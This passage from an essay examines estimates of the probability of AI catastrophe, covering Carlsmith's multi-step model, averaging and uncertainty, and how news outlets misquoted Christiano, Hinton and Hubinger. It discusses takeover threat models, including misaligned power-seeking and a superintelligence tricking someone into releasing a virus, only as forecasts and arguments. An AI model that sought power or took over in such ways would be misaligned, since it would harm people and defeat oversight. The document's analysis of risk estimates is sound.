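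A year later his flowchart gave 42.22%. He had become more optimistic about one claim, because recent AI incidents suggested that dangers would appear gradually and people would notice them, but changes to other claims outweighed this. He also dropped two of the discounts, and for the third he now averaged his figure with the superforecasters'. Their median was 0.88% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave them 60% of the weight and himself 40%:

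0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Most of the rise came from the new method, as Robins says. His old discounts would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%, while the new average would have turned the original 37.5% into 15.5%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. He mentions a logarithmic adjustment as an option but gives no strong reason for preferring the simple average.

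Another way to estimate the risk is to leave AI out and start from how long species survive. A commenter on the essay *AI might kill everyone* noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. The commenter's own guess for humanity over the next ten years was lower, at 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic is easy to check, but other mammals' record may be a poor guide because no other mammal has built AI.

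People can also work through the question without aiming for a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes reading up on the subject after he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety. He sorts arguments into layers. The first contains the objections people think of immediately, the second contains the usual answers to them, and so on. For a long time his main objection was that an AI system can't want to kill us unless it has wants. He now considers that a first-layer argument, and hopes that people who dismiss the risk for such reasons will see that answers exist.

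Gowers writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years only as a hypothetical, to ask whether he could then look his grandson in the face without trying to prevent it. He also makes one calculation that doesn't require a p(doom). If mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk started at 30% or 1%.

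### Too many steps

The most common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that multiplying many probabilities pushes the total down. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Carlsmith traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the total. Ten steps at 99% each bring it down to about 90%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, most people would be much less confident in human control than they are today, and the later probabilities ought to reflect that. Finally, a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

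How the question is framed can matter as much as the number of steps. Suppose someone never gives any step more than 80%. If they list five things that must all go wrong for humanity to be doomed, they can't put doom above 33%. If they list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, they can't put survival above 33%, so they must put doom at 67% or more. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report but thought its 5% estimate was much too low, and he believed survival needed many things to go right. Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid one particular catastrophe.

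Two reviewers had direct evidence of the effect. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he thought the multiplication had biased the result. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to 2%. He thought the number of steps might have lowered his answer, even if a catastrophe does require that many things to happen.

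Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He reworked his argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admits this isn't a very strong check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that a short list, or a single direct guess, can hide how many things have to happen. Even if multiplying many steps biases the result, that doesn't make a gut feeling more accurate. Grace also thought her model probably committed the fallacy, but guessed that this was fine.

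People can test themselves for the bias by writing down a direct estimate first and comparing it with the product. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later had 21 superforecasters review Carlsmith's report, it asked them whether their direct estimates differed from the product, and in which direction. If the two differ, the forecaster has reason to recheck both, since the difference doesn't show which one is wrong.

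### What a single value hides

A calculation like Carlsmith's gives each step a single probability, though its author may be very unsure of that number. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of possible values around an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe matters at least as much as the central estimate, because most models of the risk consist of separate steps.

Suppose a path to catastrophe has three steps, and someone gives each a 40% probability because they think the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. The product is 6.4%. If the three uncertainties are independent, this is the correct average, but it describes the possibilities poorly, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.7% or less and a one in eight chance that it is 34%. If the uncertainties are linked, so that all three figures are low or all three are high, the average rises to 17%. The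 uncertainties in AI risk may well be linked, since whatever makes alignment harder than expected could also make it harder to regain control afterwards.

Carlsmith reports his uncertainty in a footnote. With low values for every step he gets about 1%, and with high values about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. One of Robins's readers gave each step a spread of values and got a range of 1.2% to 2.9%. The reader thought this was much too narrow because it didn't allow for a mistake in the argument itself, and preferred 0.2% to 20%.

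Ranges solve only part of the problem. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and people who want one number must decide how to average them. In a comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates prefers to average on the odds scale but accepts there is a reasonable case for a simple average. His main point is that any single summary leaves out how the values are distributed.

### Working backwards, and too many decimals

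An author can also have an answer in mind before calculating. Before his first calculation, Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and his result fell in the middle of that range. He warned readers that such a match often indicates confirmation bias, but promised that he hadn't aimed for it. The reader who noticed the 9% limit suspected that Robins might have chosen other discounts if the flowchart had given a different answer. Carlsmith also adjusted his probabilities because he suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and because he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with were unusually worried about it.

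Adjusting a calculation can be legitimate. If someone's steps multiply to 40% but they can't believe the risk is above 5%, they have made a mistake somewhere, and it might be in the steps. But readers can't see an adjustment made inside a step. Robins applied his discounts separately, so anyone who rejects them can remove them and go back to 37.5%. Carlsmith mixed his general doubts into his six probabilities, so readers can't remove them.

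The decimals in 3.38% and 17.42% are harder to defend. Robins called his 60% weight for the superforecasters largely arbitrary. A weight of 50% would have made his total 21.6%, and a weight of 80% would have made it 9.1%. The extra digits are useful in the working because they let a reader check the arithmetic, but they don't belong in the headline figure. Carlsmith rounds his total to 5% and says that small differences are lost in the noise.

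### Finding the step in dispute

Readers can still use the steps despite these problems. Someone who accepts everything in Carlsmith's report except the 40% for alignment can change that figure to 80% and get an overall estimate of about 10%. Separate steps also make it easier to look for evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, but splits one of his steps into two questions: whether AI systems develop the wrong goals, and whether they seek power to achieve them.

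Breaking an estimate into steps can also show disagreements that aren't visible in the total. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thinks it unlikely that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but almost certain that such systems would do enormous damage if they were built and alignment proved hard. The engineer expects the technology to arrive but gives only a 10% chance to damage on that scale. If both learned that companies could build APS systems and left their other estimates unchanged, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

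## How far one person's number moves, and which one they stand by

Paul Christiano's reported p(doom) more than doubled within weeks in spring 2023. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed it as 10–20% in March, and the Independent reported 50% on 3 May. The two figures are estimates of different things, as he had explained in a post six days before the Independent's article, so he probably hadn't become more worried in between.

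### Three headlines from one interview

Christiano gave both numbers in a single interview with the podcast *Bankless* that April. He said there was maybe "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He also gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. Reporters made three different headlines out of this:

- Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, left out the 10 to 20% altogether and described the danger as the destruction of humanity.
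- Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quoted both numbers and put the lower one in the headline.
- Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, also used the takeover figure, but the headline kept only the top of the range.

Christiano's post of 27 April gave a separate probability for each outcome. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

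| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| of which: AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| of which: AI systems that those systems build take over later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes in Christiano's estimates overlap. The estimates imply a 9% chance that most humans die for some reason other than a takeover (20 − 11). They also imply a 24% chance that humanity ruins its future without a takeover (46 − 22), so takeover makes up less than half of the 46%. Christiano said he had treated the 9% as roughly equivalent to extinction, so it falls within the 24%. The remaining 15% covers futures in which AI never takes over and most people survive, but humanity still goes permanently wrong,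 for example because it goes crazy, as one reader summed it up.

These numbers match those in the podcast. The "50-50" is the 46%, rounded up. The 10 to 20% for a takeover with many or most people dead is consistent with the 11%, because it also includes takeovers that kill many people but fewer than half. A reporter should have used 20% for Christiano's probability that AI kills most people and 46% for his probability of a ruined future. Neither is a probability that AI destroys humanity, because he was counting cases in which more than half of all people die, and some people might survive those.

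The 10–20% in the March list may have had yet another meaning. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast on AI safety, Christiano gave 10 to 20% as the expected loss of human potential, which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the share of humanity's potential that it would destroy. A 22% chance of a takeover that would destroy two thirds of that potential on average gives an expected loss of about 15%. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he talked about the fraction of the expected future that people lose by getting alignment wrong, and put AI alignment at "like 10% doominess". Someone could easily read either figure as a chance of extinction.

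Christiano explained in a comment under the post that he wrote it because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them. One well-informed commenter, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had wrongly believed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

After the post, one online table of estimates still listed him at 50% in autumn 2026, next to the date of the Independent's article. A footnote gives his other numbers but misreports his 20% for most humans dying as 20% for extinction.

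### Half a significant figure

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", a joke that can be given a meaning. One significant figure allows nine values from 10% to 90%. Half a significant figure would allow about three, since √10 ≈ 3.2, and those might be 10%, 20% and 50%. His 22%, 20% and 46% would then round to 20%, 20% and 50%, which is how people usually quote them.

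He also wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because he has considered new evidence, but normally because his belief is too imprecise for him to give the same answer twice. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next, and 33% the day after. A reader suggested that he report the average or range of his answers, because any single answer is a random draw. That seems right, and it applies equally to someone who answers once on a podcast.

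Only his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI systems that people build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to it, and he "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". He said he had thought about the other questions a bit in passing. In the comments he added that his numbers do little more than show roughly how strongly he holds his general view. So he stands by the distinctions between the outcomes and the rough size of each number, but not the exact figures.

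### Christiano in 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote, he put the all-things-considered risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He repeated his old caveat that such numbers reflect a subjective belief and don't come from a precise model.

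These numbers can't be subtracted from the 22% he gave in 2023, because that estimate covered a takeover whenever powerful AI might arrive. If he still believed the overall risk was 22%, about two thirds of it would now fall within three years. More likely his total has gone up as well, though he didn't give a new one.

Two months later, on Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development down. He said the takeover risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) presented that comparison as an estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Someone who had also read the September footnote would conclude that his estimate of the one-year risk had risen from 4% to 10%, or by 0.98 in log-odds.

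But his September figure of 4% is already more like 10% than 1% on the log-odds scale, where the halfway point between them is about 3.2%. In percentage points, 4% is closer to 1%. Christiano was probably thinking in factors, as people usually do when they compare 10% with 1%, so his remark might describe the same belief as the footnote.

There is also evidence that he had changed his mind. Constantin's article describes what shifted his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the problem had gone from a hypothetical risk at some point to a severe one within 6 to 12 months. The safest conclusion is that he became more worried during 2026, for reasons he stated. It is unclear whether his number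 rose between September and November, because he didn't give a second estimate as exact as the first.

His 50% also reappeared that November, when he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate covers only takeover and assumes that people don't try very hard to prevent it, whereas the 50% that the Independent reported in 2023 covered every way of ruining the future and allowed for efforts to prevent it.

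The closest match from 2023 is an estimate that Christiano gave in the comments under his post, which no headline used. He put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% with realistic efforts, but warned that "no effort" was not a fully coherent condition. If the coin flip answers roughly the same question, this estimate hardly moved in three and a half years, while his view of when the danger would arrive changed a great deal. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, instead attaches the coin flip to a three-year period, which would make it much more alarming than the 2023 estimate. But this is a second-hand article on a news aggregator, and the summary published with the lectures mentions no such period.

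### Hinton, Amodei and Musk

Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are among the people whose numbers reporters quote most often. None has published a breakdown like Christiano's, so the table compiles their statements from interviews and news reports, in order of date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave Amodei's range, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted a later figure of his beside Hinton's and Musk's.

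| Date | Who | Figure | Event | Period | Medium and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton | none | AI becomes smarter than people | no new date | Newspaper interview. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more: "Obviously I no longer think that" |
| February 2024 | Amodei | 10–25% | AI destroys humanity | none | News column, in the reporters' words: "could destroy humanity" |
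| June 2024 | Hinton | over 50%, and 10–20% | doom | none | Recorded question-and-answer session. The higher figure is his independent impression, the lower one his all-things-considered estimate |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | a very bad outcome | none | Interview: things go "really, really badly" |
| August 2026 | Hinton | 10–20%, quoted to him | AI wipes out humanity | none | CNN interview: "really just making a wild guess" |
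| September 2026 | Musk | 20% | doom or extinction | none | Two news articles: "around 20%" and "as high as 20%" |
| September 2026 | Hinton | 10%, suggested to him | AI kills everyone | ten years | BBC interview: "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026 | Hinton | 10–20% | "catastrophic harm" | none | NDTV interview, where he called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate |
| November 2026 | Hinton | none | AI kills humans | about three years | Second-hand report of a planned warning to governments: a "meaningful risk" |

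Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a different question. His 25% is the top of his earlier range, and things going "really, really badly" could include disasters that fall well short of destroying humanity. Moving from the middle of the range, 17.5%, to 25% would add only 0.45 in log-odds, a change small enough to come from mood or rounding. In September 2026 Scribner again gave the range as 10–25%, but for "a catastrophic outcome". A reader comparing the three reports would see the number rise and then fall, with no sign that Amodei had reconsidered.

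Musk's 20% estimate looks steady, but that may be because journalists keep repeating it. Two articles on the same news site on the same day in September 2026 gave it as "around 20%", which would make it his best guess, and "as high as 20%", which would make it his upper limit. Neither article gives the date of the remark. Windows Central had also reported 20%, along with his view that people should explore AI anyway. Someone would have to ask Musk again to know whether he still believes the figure, since another article quoting it isn't evidence that he does.

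Hinton keeps repeating his range himself, so it is a stock answer. He has changed his mind about how soon the catastrophe might come, as his *Newsnight* remarks showed, but his percentage has stayed the same. If the report of his planned warning is right, by November he had shortened his timeline again, from ten years to about three.

### The number Hinton doesn't usually give

Hinton's two estimates from June 2024 suggest another reason for that steadiness. His own reasoning led him to a probability above 50%. He lowered this to 10–20% only after considering the views of people who think the risk is lower, and he gives interviewers the lower range.

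The adjustment is large. Suppose his own estimate was 50%, and he gave other people's views the same weight as his own by averaging the log-odds. To end up at 20%, he must have thought the others were at about 6%, and to end up at 10%, about 1.2%. If his own estimate was higher than 50%, he must have thought the others were lower still, or given them more weight.

An estimate built this way changes slowly as its author learns more. If Hinton's own figure rose from 50% to 70% and nobody else changed their mind, his public range would rise from 10–20% to about 15–28%. He would have to become much more alarmed before he needed a new stock answer. This doesn't prove that he calculates his range this way, and he may find the familiar range easy to remember.

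It is hard to say which of the two estimates he stands by, because each is his honest answer to a different question. Anyone combining his estimate with those of other experts needs the higher one, because it doesn't already include their views.

### Answering questions in writing afterwards

A spoken number becomes more useful when readers can question it and the speaker answers. In a 2019 interview, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a reassuring estimate of 90%. A reader later asked what exactly he was 90% sure of and offered several possible wordings. Shah chose the claim that advanced AI won't cause human extinction by working against humans, even if people concerned with the long-term future do nothing more to prevent it.

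That is much narrower than a 90% chance that AI turns out fine. It leaves out misuse of AI and futures that go badly wrong without anyone dying. Shah said he had thought of the narrow risk immediately because he works on it. He had also chosen his words for the three people in the conversation, because at first there was no plan to publish the interview. Before publication he had asked for a note saying which risks he meant, but the reader had trouble finding it.

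The same reader then asked how likely a terrible outcome without extinction was. Shah mostly declined to answer, saying he could imagine definitions of people's "actual" values that would make it more than 90% likely and others that would make it almost 0%. When the reader asked whether he endorsed the 0%, Shah realised he had answered the wrong question. He had been thinking of disasters in which AI doesn't work against humans, whereas the reader had asked about disasters in which humans survive, and in a live interview the 0% might well have gone uncorrected.

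Shah also warned against taking the 90% too seriously. At another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. That puts the risk between 5% and 20%, a span of 1.56 in log-odds. Christiano's range of 33% to 66% is about twice as wide in percentage points but spans 1.37 in log-odds, so the two men were about equally unsure. Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which he worked out at length, varied between 1% and 10%, a span of 2.40. All three were describing their own variation from memory, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that working out an estimate makes it steadier.

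Shah's last reason for caution was that people who give the same number can still disagree. His estimate was far from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but after they talked he thought they agreed on most things except how to combine the considerations. He expected to have less in common with a randomly chosen AI safety researcher who also said 90%.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel invited questions about his interview, which he said he had recorded about a year before its release. He had explained in it why the central argument of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential book on AI risk, no longer convinced him. When someone asked for his probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, he wrote 0.1% to 1%.

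Another reader remembered Garfinkel saying on the podcast that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, and worked out that it must once have been 1% to 10%. Garfinkel replied that those numbers sounded reasonable and were roughly his own. This is a very clear change of mind, because he kept to the same subject, said how far he had moved, and explained which argument no longer persuaded him. He had no new evidence about AI but had examined an old argument more closely.

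In his later review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel multiplied the probabilities of the six steps and got 0.4%, well inside the range of 0.1% to 1% he had written earlier. Without the calculation, he would have guessed 2%, which is above that range. Carlsmith's question is narrower, so his guess should have been below it.

### How much movement is too much

A reader of Christiano's 2023 post asked him how far his probabilities would move if he reviewed all the public information and thought really hard. The reader accepted that Christiano couldn't predict the direction, but hoped he could estimate the size.

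In an essay on how beliefs about AI should change, Carlsmith explains that a rational person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will later be ten times as high. Suppose someone is at 1% today but sees a 60% chance of being at 2% next year. Even if they would otherwise drop to zero, their expected future probability is 1.2%, so they should already be at 1.2%.

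People can still predict which way their estimates will probably move. Take someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that companies build human-level AI by a certain date, and a 10% chance of doom if they do. That person's estimate of doom is 8%. It has an 80% chance of rising to 10%, when the technology arrives, and a 20% chance of falling to zero, when the date passes without it. The estimate will probably rise, but only by two percentage points. Carlsmith worries about people who get much more frightened with each new model, even though they had expected better models all along. He admits that this has happened to him.

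The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the same reasoning into a test of whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much. The test measures uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the forecaster's probability. This measure peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes in p equals the expected fall in p(1−p).

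The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. A rational forecaster's q must equal p on average, because otherwise they should move today. Writing E for the average over all the news that might come:

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

E[p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

The two results are the same, and adding them up over many days gives the rule for a whole series. On average, each move should be matched by a gain in the forecaster's certainty.

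Christiano's estimates of 50%, 66% and 33% show how the test works. The changes are 16 and 33 points, so the movement is 0.16² + 0.33² ≈ 0.135. His uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.221, a drop of only 0.029. The movement is more than four times the drop, as we would expect from someone whose answers vary without new information.

These three numbers don't prove that Christiano was irrational. He made them up to illustrate his imprecision, and nobody recorded him giving them on successive days. The rule also holds only on average, so a perfectly rational forecaster who heard alarming news one day and reassuring news the next could produce exactly this sequence.

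Over many answers, though, noise soon becomes obvious. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect their squared changes to add up to 0.25, however long the question stays open. If someone picked 33%, 50% or 66% at random every day, their squared changes would average about 0.036 a day and reach that total in about a week.

The test needs a fixed question with a fixed deadline, and hardly any of the public series have one. Hinton estimates the risk of different events in different interviews. Even Christiano's careful "over the next year" covers a different twelve months in November than it did in September. Carl Feynman, the engineer who adjusts his estimate every few weeks, has the closest thing to a usable record, but he has made only a few of those estimates public. One is a peak of 70-something percent that he recalled afterwards, and picking out a peak in hindsight exaggerates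 how much the estimate moved.

### Asking the same people again

The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same question more than once. Averages for a whole field can't replace this, because they can also change when new people join. In an argument under his post, Garfinkel recalled that people concerned with the long-term future had become less sure, over about three years, that powerful AI would come soon and suddenly. He doubted that new evidence explained the shift, since many of the influential arguments could have appeared a decade earlier. Another researcher disagreed, saying that most people he could think of still held roughly the views they had held in 2017. The other researcher thought the average had changed because younger people with different views had joined. Both were relying on memories of colleagues, and a record of individual answers would have settled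 the matter.

Some surveys are set up to record the same person's estimates over time. Baobao Zhang and colleagues re-contacted AI researchers who had answered an earlier survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of forecasters. But when a person's two answers are years apart, the difference between them reflects both noise and what the person has learned since. To separate the two, a survey would also have to repeat a question after a week or so, when respondents have probably forgotten their exact answers but have heard little news. The difference over that week would be mostly noise, and only a larger difference over the following years would count as a change of mind.

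Such a retest shouldn't reward people for sticking to an answer. Carlsmith argues that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops".

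## What news reports do with a number

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate of the risk on X in September 2026. It is a good case for studying how news reports treat a number, because he gave it in one short sentence and many outlets repeated it within days.

### Two posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his words and Hubinger's reply. Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

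Hubinger answered that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Reports give both 8 and 9 September as the date because it was still the 8th in California and already the 9th in Europe.

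He then clarified which danger he had in mind, without lowering the 10%. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, a Sky News report on a British radio station's website, quotes him as writing that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

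Hubinger did not explain in either post how he had arrived at the figure, so it counts as a short written guess, even though he had worked on the subject for years. In his wording, "we" could mean Anthropic's staff or everyone who builds AI, but "I personally" makes the number his alone. "It" presumably means that AI kills everyone, not just that AI becomes able to. ">10%" is a lower limit, which fits both 11% and 60%. He would probably have chosen a higher limit if he had believed 60%, but readers can only guess how far above 10% his estimate was.

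### What changed in the retelling

Several outlets reported Hubinger's estimate accurately in the body of an article but not at the top. Examples include Maxwell's article on the San Francisco site SFist; the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*; Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026); and *AI can kill all humans within next decade* in Hyderabad's Siasat Daily.

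| Article | In the headline or summary | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | 10% | More than 10% |
| Los Angeles Times | "Researchers" estimate more than 10% "this decade" | Hubinger estimates more than 10% within the next decade |
| Chen | Coxon warns of 10% by 2030 | Hubinger puts it above 10% within the next decade |
| The Siasat Daily | AI "can" kill all humans | Hubinger puts it at more than 10% |

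Someone other than the reporter often writes the headline, which may explain part of this pattern. Many readers never get further than the headline.

Dropping "more than" turns a lower limit into a best guess. If Hubinger's best guess were 30%, a report of 10% would understate it by 1.35 in log-odds.

The period changed because "decade" can mean any ten years or a calendar decade. Hubinger's "next decade" runs until September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" comes in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. Some writers attached Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few paragraphs later described it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, made the opposite mistake and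 gave Coxon's warning a ten-year period.

If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years. The shorter deadline therefore makes Hubinger sound more than twice as worried as he said he was. His actual estimate for 2030 could be closer to 4% or to 10%, since he thinks the danger depends on when AI systems start to improve themselves, and he gave no date for that.

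Other reports attributed the figure to the wrong person. The Canadian newspaper L'Express wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years, and a Chinese news site had also credited the figure to him. A reader who sees Hubinger named in one article and Coxon in another could easily think that two researchers had each arrived at 10%. *Shut It Down* (2026), from the South African site Briefly, confused the two men the other way round and introduced Hubinger as a former employee who "worked at Anthropic". This changes how his post reads, because he was talking about the plans of a company where he still leads the relevant team.

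The headline of a Fortune article by Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made a smaller change. Coxon had reported what people at the companies believe, and the headline presented it as his own claim. He clearly shares the fear, so the headline isn't unfair to him. But it leaves out his report of what his colleagues believe, which they can confirm or deny and which Hubinger had just confirmed.

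The Los Angeles Times' summary attributed one man's estimate to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers". The writer Cal Newport went much further by titling a commentary *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, which turns an employee's warning into a threat from the company.

News reports can also present a belief as a fact. Fox Business gave McGreevy's (2026) article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, a second title for browsers and search engines, in which a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the risk is greater than 10 percent. "Admits" implies that the figure is right and that Anthropic had been hiding it. The words "despite knowing", later in the headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, have the same effect.

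The word "could" can also obscure an estimate. "AI could kill all humans" means only that it is possible, and many people who think it very unlikely would agree. A probability is an estimate of how likely that is. Many reports combined the two and gave a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which, read literally, might be the chance that AI becomes capable of it. Fox Business kept the number but left out "could", which was probably closer to what Hubinger meant. The Siasat Daily's headline left out the number, so its phrase "can kill all humans" might even describe the AI systems people use today, whose risk Hubinger called low.

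Some changes fit none of these types:

- Maxwell's opening sentence says that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger stated no such condition. If he had, his overall estimate would be lower, because people might put the safeguards in place.
- Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* gave more than 10% as the chance of "AI killing humans". Without "all", a single death would be enough.
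- Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, quoted Hubinger as thinking that the percentage "will exceed 10%" within the decade. That is a forecast about his future estimate, and it implies that his present one is lower.
- Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* joined the two halves of the post so that the 10% became the chance that researchers believe AI could kill everyone.

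Haste doesn't explain all of this. The journalist Yashar Ali's Substack summary, posted the same evening, named the right man, kept "greater than 10%" and "within the next decade", and made clear that the estimate was a personal view (Ali, 2026). Shendruk had a week, and wrote specifically to warn people about the number.

### Reports that kept the qualifications

Accurate reports took no more space than the others. The first sentence of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives Hubinger's employer, the lower limit of his estimate and the period it covers, and presents the figure as his belief. The article then quotes most of the post but omits his clarification about current models. The Sky News report includes that clarification in its second sentence.

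The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* stressed that Hubinger hadn't left Anthropic, but joked in a subheading that the figure was just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. Forecasters can check football odds against many past seasons, so the comparison makes the extinction estimate seem better tested than it is.

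The Indian newspaper Financial Express did the most to explain what kind of number the 10% was. It told readers that Anthropic had not officially given extinction a 10% probability, that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, and that there was "no hard data" behind such claims. It repeated most of this in a disclaimer at the end.

A few journalists questioned the basis for the estimate. Scribner wrote in Axios that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. L'Express named the wrong man, but it did ask how anyone could calculate such odds.

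In a report that Scripps News republished, CNN said the numbers sounded precise but asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making such a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake ruins it. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies keep people from building them.

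Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought these details irrelevant because a system that keeps improving itself would find methods people can't imagine. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", fine for a casual conversation but not for writing laws. The exchange shows readers where the disagreement lies, which they couldn't have learned from the number, but it doesn't settle whether 10% is too high. Someone who agrees with Xing would think a hostile AI system unlikely to kill everyone, even if they expected such systems to exist.

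CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Hubinger's boss, Dario Amodei, whether he shared the assessment and what probability he would give, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he wouldn't name a figure because a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of something going wrong was very low if people took the right paths and could be "even higher than that" if they took the wrong one. Amodei had given reporters percentages before, but this time he gave two conditional estimates without numbers. To work out his overall estimate, a listener would also need to know how likely he thinks people are to take the right paths.

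### An old answer reported as a change

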